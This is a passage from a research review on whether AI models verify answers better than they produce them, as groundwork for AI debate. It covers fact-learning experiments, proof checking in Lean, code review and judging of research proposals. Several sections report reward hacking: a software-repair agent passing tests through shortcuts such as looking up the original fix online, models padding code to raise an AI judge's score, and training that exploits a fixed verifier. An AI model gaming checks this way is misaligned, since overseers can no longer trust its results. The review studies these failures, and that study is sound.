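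Verification improved when the researchers gave models explicit criteria for judging a solution. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) also improved verification in coding, robotics and medicine by splitting the judgement into separate criteria, using a finer scale and repeating the evaluation. A critic's objection in a debate could likewise give the judge something specific to check. But because the critic chooses the objection most likely to win, it may help the judge less than criteria that researchers chose to be useful.

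*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* finds that reasoning models often evaluate a piece of reasoning by working out their own answer. When they do, verification is about as hard as solving, and a model that would make a mistake when solving the problem is likely to repeat it when checking.

*Do Before You Judge*, by Lin, Wei and colleagues, compared 11 models on 21 tasks and found only a weak correlation between how well they answered and how well they judged, mainly because the response being judged swayed their verdicts. The correlation was stronger when each model answered first and used its answer as a reference. This method suits a verifier that can solve the problem, but the judge in a debate usually can't, so its own answer would be a poor reference.

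### Questions about a supplied passage

In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026), two models answered questions about passages, and each then judged its own answers. On three of four benchmarks (SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA), the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts. The passages contained all the information the models needed, so missing knowledge does not explain the wrong judgments, though it might for trivia questions.

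Bandyopadhyay attributes the reversal to how little the models used the passage when judging. Attention weights, which control how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, were three to five times lower for the passage during judging than during answering. The models also paid hardly any attention to the answer they were judging. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what determines a model's output, but the finding is consistent with models judging answers without checking them against the passage.

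Judges may also rely on their own knowledge instead of the evidence they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee et al., 2026) finds that models sometimes do this when grading answers against a supplied reference. In debates where the critic's best evidence is a quotation, such a judge could overlook it.

The reversal may be less damaging than it appears, because a judge that accepted everything would have been right exactly as often as the model answered correctly. With p for the solve rate, t for the share of correct answers accepted and f for the share of wrong answers accepted, the difference between judging and answering is

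verification accuracy − solve rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) − p(1 − t).

The first term is the share of all answers that the judge correctly rejected, and the second is the share it wrongly rejected. A negative result means that the judge rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. A judge's tendency to accept answers can't by itself make the result negative, because it moves both terms towards zero.

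When a model answers most questions correctly, the judge has few errors to catch, so a few false alarms are enough to outnumber the ones it catches. This could also explain the exception, since questions that require linking several facts are probably harder to answer and would give the judge more errors to catch.

Bandyopadhyay also trained the models further on each task. Training on answering made them accept too many answers, and training on judging made them worse at answering. A developer who trains one model to act as both debater and judge might therefore improve it in one role and make it worse in the other.

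### Learning, forgetting and updating a fact

Researchers studying existing models usually can't tell how often a fact appeared in the training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote 25 facts on each of six subjects, including medicine and politics, and stated each fact in ten different sentences. They then trained eight models on these sentences, using two sizes from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The models had about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

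The models were trained only on the statements, not on questions about them. After each pass through the statements, the researchers asked a model to name the cure, to judge the correct cure and to judge a wrong one. Models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At one stage they judged cures well above chance but could name almost none correctly. With more training, the gap usually closed as generation caught up, but it remained throughout for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models.

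The researchers tested whether the models only seemed to verify early because they had learned to say yes to anything about Hoibalbali. They asked questions such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, and the models' accuracy on these hardly changed during training. They also asked both whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that always saying yes would not raise a model's accuracy.

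The next experiment tested forgetting by training the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined gradually and then levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in models trained longer on the invented facts. A critic might therefore recognise a false claim about something it had learned long ago, even if it could no longer supply the correct answer.

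In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact in the training sentences. The models began to give the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It makes sense because none of the training sentences marked the old answer as no longer true. News articles also tend to report a new fact without mentioning that the old one is out of date.

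Commercial models were tested for the same effect using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models had more trouble rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. However, an old chart position remains true for its own week, so the models may only have confused the dates.

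In a debate about a fact that has changed, a critic in this state might see nothing wrong with the outdated answer, and a judge might find both answers plausible. The critic would have to argue about dates rather than rely on the judge to notice the error.

### Well-known and rare facts

The training experiments suggest that a model needs to see a fact a certain number of times to verify it and more times to produce it. With few exposures the model can do neither, and with many it can do both, so there is a gap only in between, when it can verify the fact but not produce it.

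Davidson and colleagues looked for these regimes in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models by asking them about events from 2002 to 2024. They expected the web to cover S&P 500 closing prices most, basketball scores less and winning lottery numbers very little. They also expected it to cover recent events more than older ones. The models passed through the regimes in the predicted order, and did so earlier for the better-covered subjects. They did not fully reach the third regime for lottery numbers in any year.

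The size of the gap in these models is less certain, because plain verification accuracy includes lucky guesses. The researchers point out that their reported differences between verification and generation leave out the correction for guessing. A rough correction is possible if we assume that a model recognises a share k of the facts and guesses about the rest, with some fixed tendency to say yes. Then

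k = true values accepted + false values rejected − 1,

whatever that tendency is. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average results at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Correct answers produced | True values accepted | False values rejected | Recognised beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22% |
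| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

For every model except Nano, the last column is within five points of the first. So on average, these five models recognised about as many facts as they could produce, and guessing can explain nearly all of the 18-to-33-point differences between their verdicts and their answers. After the correction, the gap also no longer appears to shrink in larger models. Nano did worse than guessing would, so the assumption doesn't fit it.

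A gap remains in the middle regime. For the basketball games around 2013 discussed earlier, the same formula implies that GPT 5.4 recognised 68% of the scores, 18 points more than it could produce. This gap doesn't show in the average, which also includes facts the models knew well and facts they hardly knew. In some places the models must also have misjudged values they could produce. The false closing prices, for instance, were within 2% of the true ones and may have been easy to mistake for them.

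The three regimes can explain why some studies seem to disagree. A test of famous facts should show little or no gap, since the models can both produce and verify them. A test of rarer facts can show a large gap, but the gap disappears again if the facts are too obscure. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions because the models may already have seen the facts often enough to produce them as well as verify them.

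That can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model answered fewer than half of those questions correctly. The questions may instead have been a mixture of well-known and barely known facts, with few in between. Song and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers. A model has already rated its own wrong answer as plausible, so that answer is probably harder for it to reject than a value that a researcher altered at random.

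The gap helps debate only on facts within a narrow range of obscurity. A critic may recognise a false claim about a moderately obscure fact even if it could not have recalled the fact itself, but if the fact is too obscure, neither the critic nor an identical opponent knows it.

### Tasks, models or measures?

How much verification helps depends on the task. Lu and colleagues used the same models and the same measure on nine tasks, and verification improved answers most on school and competition mathematics, sudoku and the logic task 3-SAT. It helped less on common-sense questions and on exam questions in science and social science. They argue that checking an answer to such a question takes much the same knowledge as answering it.

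Verification also helped less with multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. There is a shortcut for checking the product, though Lu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the lack of one. The shortcut is to multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results. It saves far less work than the shortcut for sudoku, and it helps only if the model uses it.

Judging can also be easier than generating outside mathematics and logic. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß tested whether models know what is appropriate to say in a given context. In three settings, many models were much better at judging whether a remark was appropriate than at producing an appropriate one. This counts against the rule that the gap exists only where a formal procedure can check answers.

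The gap also depends on which models are used, particularly on whether a model judges its own work. Lu and colleagues found that verification by other models helped more on tasks that were easier to solve, while self-verification helped little on any task. Two studies of the same task could therefore disagree because one had a model verify its own answers and the other had it verify answers from a different model family.

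The choice of measure can even change whether the gap is positive or negative. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and, as a verifier, accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 30% of wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they match the pattern of verifiers readily accepting correct answers and missing errors.

- If a researcher tests the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy is 62.5%, which is 27.5 points below the solve rate.
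- If it judges the model's own answers, its accuracy is 88.5%, or 1.5 points below the solve rate.
- If the researcher keeps only the answers that it accepts, accuracy rises from 90% to 92.4%.

The first two results look like reversals, while the third is a small positive gap. Lower accuracy at verifying than at solving therefore doesn't show that the verdicts are useless. The two accuracies are also hard to compare when the tasks have different chance levels, since guessing gives 50% on a right-or-wrong verdict but only 25% on a question with four options.

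The gap also depends on how researchers obtain the verdict. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that small models that are poor at generating answers still carry strong information about answer quality in their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. The researchers extracted this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. A model may therefore detect more than its poor written verdicts show. This would help with the detection condition, but a number from a probe doesn't show a debate judge what the flaw is.

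Some verifiers, however, are poor critics whichever measure is used. GPT-4 scored 19% on subtle summaries, and verifiers missed errors in nearly correct solutions. In both cases the wrong answers resembled right ones, and debate would often give verifiers answers of this kind.

### Judges that accept too readily

Five of the six models in the table accepted true values more often than they rejected false ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally good at both. More reasoning made the imbalance worse in the GPT 5.4 models. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true values but rejected only 43% of false ones, and Nano rejected only 17%. In the smallest Gemini model, more reasoning removed the imbalance, mostly because the model accepted fewer true values.

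Davidson and colleagues connect the tendency with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Models also seem to avoid saying that they can't tell. The GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to produce an answer when they were likely to get it wrong, but no model ever declined to give a verdict. When asked about a lottery draw from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the numbers because it reasoned that statements in such prompts usually match the records.

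Training models to reason can have a similar effect. When Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after this training, the trained models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones.

A critic from a different model family would still miss some of the errors that the judge misses. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17% of the time, more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For false closing prices, they did so only 3% of the time, but that was more than three times the rate expected by chance.

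Some verifiers lean towards rejecting rather than accepting, including the program-writing verifiers described earlier and GPT-4.1 when it reviewed circuits. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often reject correct answers to hard problems. Models may lean towards accepting when someone presents a short statement as true, and towards rejecting when the task is to look for faults in a long piece of work. No experiment described here varied only the instruction, so the length and difficulty of the work could also explain the difference.

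A judge's readiness to accept answers would harm some debate formats more than others. Suppose GPT 5.4 Mini, at medium effort, judged answers as it judged these facts. If the judge rules on a single answer and the proposer's reward is the share of votes for that answer, a true answer would earn 0.91 on average and a false one 0.57. Training would still favour true answers, but a false one would earn more than half the maximum reward unless the critic changed the judge's mind.

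When the judge has to choose between a true answer and a false one, the same tendency does less damage because it helps both answers. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge would accept only the true answer 39% of the time and only the false one 5% of the time. It would accept both 52% of the time, and the debate would have to settle those cases.

The judge might accept the critic's claims as readily as a proposed answer. A false objection to a sound answer is also a confident statement, and a judge that can't check either would have no basis for favoring one over the other. The experiments on facts measured only how models respond to a proposed answer, so they don't show which side would benefit in a full debate.

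The critic can also accept answers too readily. If the format lets the critic agree with the proposer, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, it would then endorse wrong answers, and the judge would see two models supporting the same mistake. A developer could prevent this by requiring the critic to always object, but then it would also have to attack correct answers.

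## Does checking cost less than producing in code and mathematics, and does that last?

In most of the studies described so far, the verifier had to judge an answer. Mathematics and programming also allow mechanical checks, in which a computer follows fixed rules, for example by running a program's tests or checking each step of a formal proof. Mechanical checks can take far less work than producing the answer. When a check needs judgement, as in grading a written proof or reviewing code, the saving is smaller and less certain. Either kind of check can stop working once a developer trains a model to pass it.

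### A proof that a computer checked in minutes

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

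*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in about 28 minutes on 80 threads. A person would take far longer to read the AI's written explanation of the proof, which runs to more than 250,000 pages (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). At two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work.

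The checking program saved this work, and a judge reading the proof could not have. The program applies a small set of logical rules to each step without needing to understand the argument, so it checks a proof written to deceive the same way as an honest one, and nobody has to find a flaw and explain it. The case is therefore not evidence that Claude or a mathematician could find a mistake in an argument this long. Debate is also unnecessary for questions that a sound checking program can settle.

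### What the computer leaves to people

Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A version that refers to "natural numbers" looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

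This was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other theorems need far more reading. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully.

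A mismatch can also be obvious only to an expert. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 cases counted in the post, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a dishonest debater could. The honest debater could point out the mismatch, but to confirm it the judge would have to read Lean or trust someone who can.

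The checking programs can also have bugs. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in such discoveries. Lean's developers responded by encouraging many independent checkers and building some that are proven never to accept a false theorem. Two of these were among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

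### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Most proofs are written for people, and a grader has to judge whether each step follows. The best models of 2025 did about as well as human graders when they only had to judge whether a model-written proof was correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders were right 90.4% of the time, GPT-5 89.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 70.6%, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points for the first three. Grading the test set once cost $118 with GPT-5 and $4 with an open Qwen3 model that was right 81.8% of the time.

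Averaging over many proofs can make an automatic grader seem to agree with human experts more than it does. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares such a grader with experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The average grades it gave each model correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and the paper still recommends that people check individual grades. Individual mistakes matter in debate because the judge rules on one answer at a time.

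Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested a grader on the more demanding task of picking the best of 16 proofs. Their grader marks proofs from 0 to 7. Its picks averaged 4.14 marks, close to the 4.62 for picks based on human grades. Picks by a simple grader that only called proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48. So verification of the same proofs can look nearly as good as an expert's or much worse, depending on how the researcher asks for the verdict.

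Planted errors are harder for models to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Each error was meant to cost a particular number of marks. Two experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most, and none of the 20 models agreed with the experts that well. These solutions resemble what a debater hiding a flaw would write more closely than ordinary model mistakes do, although partial marks are also harder to agree on than a right-or-wrong verdict.

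Ospanov and colleagues improved the grading with a method that resembles consultancy. A model writes a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7, then judges how fair each justification is, returning more often to the promising ones. This beat the grader of Ma and colleagues by 26% on the agreement measure. It also beat taking the majority of 16 independent grades, so repeated sampling alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Seeing a case for each verdict seems to help a judge even when the judge wrote all the cases itself. The researchers also considered having the model argue for one mark against another, which would have been closer to debate, but found that this used too many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

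### The computing cost of a verdict

Checking is less useful if it takes as much computation as solving the problem again. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to spend a fixed amount of computation on a problem. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions and gives the most common final answer. In model verification, it writes fewer solutions, checks each one several times in writing and keeps the one with the best average verdict.

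If the model writes S solutions and checks each of them V times, the cost is proportional to

S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Singhi and colleagues found that good checks were often longer than the solutions, because they went over several steps before reaching a verdict, and they allowed their trained verifiers twice the length (λ = 2). Checking a solution 32 times then makes it as expensive as 65 unchecked solutions.

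Earlier comparisons had not counted the computation used for verification. In the main experiment, verification looked four times as efficient as voting when only the number of solutions was counted, but it needed eight times as much computation to do equally well. The first row of the table shows this experiment, and the other rows show four more with different models or problems.

| Model | Problems | Computation needed to match voting | Best improvement over voting |
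|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times the computation |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double, at 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

Verification helped most on hard problems like those in AIME, an advanced high-school mathematics competition. The most common answer to such problems is often wrong, and a good verifier can pick out a rare correct one. A verifier trained to check answers needed up to 16 times less computation than one that was only prompted.

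These results count against the idea that checking is naturally quick, at least for solutions of a page or less. They hurt the case for debate less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, voting needs short final answers that a computer can compare, and proofs, plans and large programs don't have them. Second, debate depends mainly on how much work the judge has to do, so a developer can run a critic for longer than the proposer if the judge needs only a minute to check its objection.

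### OpenAI's code reviewer

Checking is more likely to take little effort when the work takes a lot of searching to produce. A model that changes a large program may have to explore many files and try several designs, while a reviewer only has to find a flaw in the result. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) studied this at OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, using a version of the company's Codex model trained to review code. This model can read the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms.

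They gave the reviewer different token budgets and measured how many known problems it found. Even when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, the reviewer's performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

The test contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, so any new bugs the reviewer found with more time did not count. The confirmed bugs came from the comments of an earlier OpenAI reviewer, so the test mostly left out bugs that such models tend to miss, which matter most for debate. The reviewer may therefore find a much smaller share of all serious bugs than it found in the test.

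The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex generates without human help, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. For changes written by people, 53% of the reviewer's comments do. The 46% and 53% figures don't measure the reviewer's accuracy, because an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on the reviewer a serious risk.

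They judge a comment by whether it is worth the developer's time, which they write as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The middle term expresses debate's checking condition as an amount of effort, which can be large. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even experienced engineers find it hard to assess comments on code that isn't theirs. Several times, she had first thought a comment on her own old code was wrong and realised only after an hour of close study that the reviewer was right, so a hurried judge would have rejected valid objections.

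To keep developers' trust, OpenAI set the reviewer not to report many possible problems. During training, OpenAI instead uses automated checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and accepts the false alarms. A critic in debate training can't report possible problems as freely, because the judge may believe the false ones.

The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it should improve at both together. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They compare how often the reviewer raises useful points about code written by Codex and by people, and report that it remains similarly effective on both.

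### The argument that verification has become the harder part

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues that now that coding agents produce complicated programs easily, checking whether a program does what the user wanted has become harder than writing one. Any automatic check captures only part of what the user wanted, and users often can't state that in full until they see a program that gets it wrong.

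The Qwen team judges checks by three criteria:

- Scalability: the check is cheap enough to use throughout training.
- Faithfulness: it reflects what the user actually wanted.
- Robustness: it stays accurate on unusual or deceptive work, and as the model trains against it.

A check should be scalable, faithful to what the user wanted, and robust to exploitation by the model, but most checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wanted. AI judges are scalable and more faithful than tests, but a model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

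Even tests can reward the wrong behavior. The Qwen team trained an agent to repair real software and rewarded it when the repaired program passed its tests. The agent learned shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair online. In a second training run, a monitor examined each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. The table gives the average results on three benchmarks.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
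|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The first agent scored nearly 8 points higher on the tests, but its honest solve rate was 20 points lower. Late in its training, that rate fell sharply while the pass rate could stay high. The second agent's honest score may be somewhat too high, because the same monitor was used to train the agent and to measure the score, and any shortcut the monitor missed would count as honest. The team tried to limit this by regularly reviewing new attempts and adding the shortcuts they found to the monitor's list.

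An AI judge that saw only the code and screenshots of web pages failed in a different way, because models raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that watched the finished page being clicked through in a browser avoided this. Running the program made part of the judgement a mechanical check, so extra code that did nothing earned no credit.

To judge entire programs written from a description, the team used an agent that inspects and tests the code. It chose the best of up to four programs between 54% and 70% of the time, depending on the model, with Claude Opus 4.7 highest. Early versions often read the code without running it. Others fixed bugs before grading, or explained away failed tests. Clearer instructions helped, but an even longer list of rules made the results worse.

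Training on programs that the agent approved gave a score of 23.5, against 21.6 for the same number of programs chosen at random. Training on all the programs, about twice as many, gave 24.8. In this experiment, the agent's selection was better than random, but using more programs raised the score more than selecting good ones.

*The Verification Horizon* doesn't compare the effort of checking code with the effort of writing it, so its evidence doesn't establish that checking is now harder than writing. It also holds checking to a stricter standard than OpenAI's study did. A reviewer succeeds by finding one serious bug, but a reward has to be right about the whole program, including everything that nobody thought to test. The two findings can therefore both be true. A critic in a debate has the easier task of finding a serious flaw, but the debate's verdict is still used as a reward for the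 whole answer.

### Why a fixed check wears out

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested a similar idea on very short programs made from six arithmetic operations. One verifier ran each program and counted how many of eight examples the program got right. The other had learned to predict this score from the operations and their order, without running the program. Each verifier picked the program it scored highest out of N random ones.

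When candidate programs were run to pick the best one, the true score of the chosen program rose steadily, from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When the learned verifier picked the program, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, while the verifier's ratings kept rising. The larger search had found more programs that the verifier rated highly but that didn't work.

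A simple statistical model predicts only part of this. If true quality and the verifier's score both follow bell curves, on the same scale, with correlation ρ, then

expected quality of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates.

A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 would get half the benefit of a perfect one at every N, but its picks would never get worse as N grew. In the experiment, the picks did get worse, because the verifier's mistakes had a pattern that search could find. In a larger set of programs, the learned verifier's results levelled off instead of falling, so a collapse isn't inevitable.

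AI judges showed a milder form of the problem on ordinary programming tasks. As the number of candidate programs grew, a weak judge's picks fell further behind those made by running real tests, while a stronger judge's picks fell behind less. Instructing a model to fool the judge did not raise its programs' ratings, but choosing among many honest attempts still turned up programs that the judge badly overrated. A debate judge could likewise face misleading answers from models that were not trying to mislead it.

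Reinforcement learning made the problem worse. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed learned verifier, the verifier's ratings rose while the true score fell by 90%. When they updated the verifier with real results for a tenth of the outputs, the true score stayed six times as high as with the fixed verifier. These experiments are small, but their results agree with those of the Qwen team's much larger ones.

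The Qwen team's conclusion is too broad for formal mathematics. A sound proof checker stays reliable as models improve, provided it checks the right statement. The conclusion does apply to checks that stand in for something harder to define, which include most judged checks.

Developers can keep such a check useful by improving it alongside the model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* alternated between training a proof verifier and using it to train the proof writer. As the proofs became harder to grade, the developers used more computation to label them automatically, then trained the verifier on those labels. This avoids human grading but, like other self-training, can pass on the verifier's consistent mistakes. Debate also updates part of the check, because the critic trains against the proposer. But the judge doesn't improve with them if it is a person or a weaker model that the developers leave unchanged.

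## Is there a gap in research proposals, writing and other open-ended work?

The generator-verifier gap is hard to measure on open-ended tasks, which include much of alignment research. Researchers can score a model's verdicts on code and proofs against the results of tests and proof checkers, but they have nothing comparable for research proposals or short stories, because even experts often disagree about which of two is better. Recent studies show that models are often poor judges of such work, but few of these studies measure how well the same models produce it.

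### Substitutes for ground truth

Researchers have tried several substitutes for a right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals they preferred. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reviewers' soundness scores for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with those pursued in published papers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers carried out ideas and reviewers then scored the results. For *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged short stories so that they knew at least one flaw in each.

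All of these can mislead. Reviewers of a finished paper know whether the experiments worked, but a judge who reads only the plan doesn't. The same background could have led to many good questions besides the published one. A good idea can also fail because somebody carried it out badly.

Expert preferences are a reliable standard only to the extent that experts agree. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. At first, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Each researcher then discussed their scores with another researcher and revised them. After the discussion, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with 77% of these preferences.

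An agreement rate is not the same as accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

A = q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 53% corresponds to experts who are right 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% to experts who are right 87% of the time. A perfect judge would match the second group's labels only 87% of the time, so a score of 100% isn't a sensible target. If the experts share a mistaken view, though, they can agree often and still be wrong.

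Some of the disagreements would be hard for any critic to resolve. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 of them by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A critic could more easily help with the 17% in which someone had misread the proposal, or the 9% in which someone didn't know about earlier work, because it could point to the relevant passage or paper.

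Even a reliable judging score doesn't establish a gap, because a model that agrees with experts about 60% of proposals might write excellent proposals or terrible ones. To find a gap, a researcher has to score writing and judging on the same scale. The best-of-N comparison that Saunders and colleagues used for summaries would do this without ground truth. Experts would compare the proposal a model rates highest among its own with an ordinary one.

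None of the five studies reports a clean version of that test. The table shows what each one measured. For SoundnessBench, the table gives balanced accuracy on the 327 proposals that people also judged.

| Study | Standard | Model's judging score | Score from guessing | People's score | Same model's own work scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Researchers' preferences | 60% (best model) | 50% | 77% | Yes, for one model, on another scale |
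| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' soundness scores | 69% (best model) | 50% | 75% | No |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Two experts' choices | 22–40% agreement | 19–36% | 60% agreement | Yes, on another scale |
| Si and colleagues | Scores after the work was done | No model judged | – | Weak correlation | Yes |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Planted damage to stories | 0.59 out of 1 (best model) | Unknown | Not scored | No |

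### Judging research plans

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the other models scored between 41% and 59%. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times out of 20, so even the best score is at the edge of what guessing would usually produce. The same proposals also appear in several pairs, which makes the scores noisier.

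Small changes to the task moved the scores a lot. When the models gave their own opinion, instead of predicting what a particular researcher would prefer as they normally did, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. The difference between model and human scores also depends on which pairs are included. After Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the experts about 70%.

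The models and the researchers seem to have favoured different qualities in the proposals. Each model compared the proposals on importance, tractability and novelty. Fable 5's overall preferences correlated at 0.75 with its own ratings of importance and at 0.12 with its ratings of novelty. The researchers' preferences correlated with the same ratings at 0.23 and 0.36. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work on peer review, where models focused on technical validity and gave too little weight to novelty.

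Ho and colleagues tested whether models can judge technical validity. They took 1,099 ICLR submissions that reviewers had clearly rated as sound or unsound, and had a model extract the hypothesis and planned experiments from each, without the results. Twelve models then judged whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

On average, the models approved 92% of the sound plans but rejected only 26% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, they rejected 80% of the unsound plans but approved only 36% of the sound ones. Average balanced accuracy went from 59% to 58%, so on average the strict prompt made the models more likely to reject plans but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. The effect varied between models. GPT-5.4 had the best balanced accuracy with the ordinary prompt, 70%, but rejected every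 plan when told to be strict. Five other models improved by about 4 to 10 points, including Gemini 3 Flash (from 59% to 68%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 63% to 69%).

People and models performed more similarly than these averages suggest. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing results, one researcher per plan. They agreed with the ICLR reviewers on about 260 plans (calculated from the published percentages), for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 69% on the same plans with the ordinary prompt. Some of the remaining disagreement probably arose because only the reviewers had seen the results. Ho and colleagues left out papers with middling scores, so both people and models would probably do worse on a typical set of submissions.

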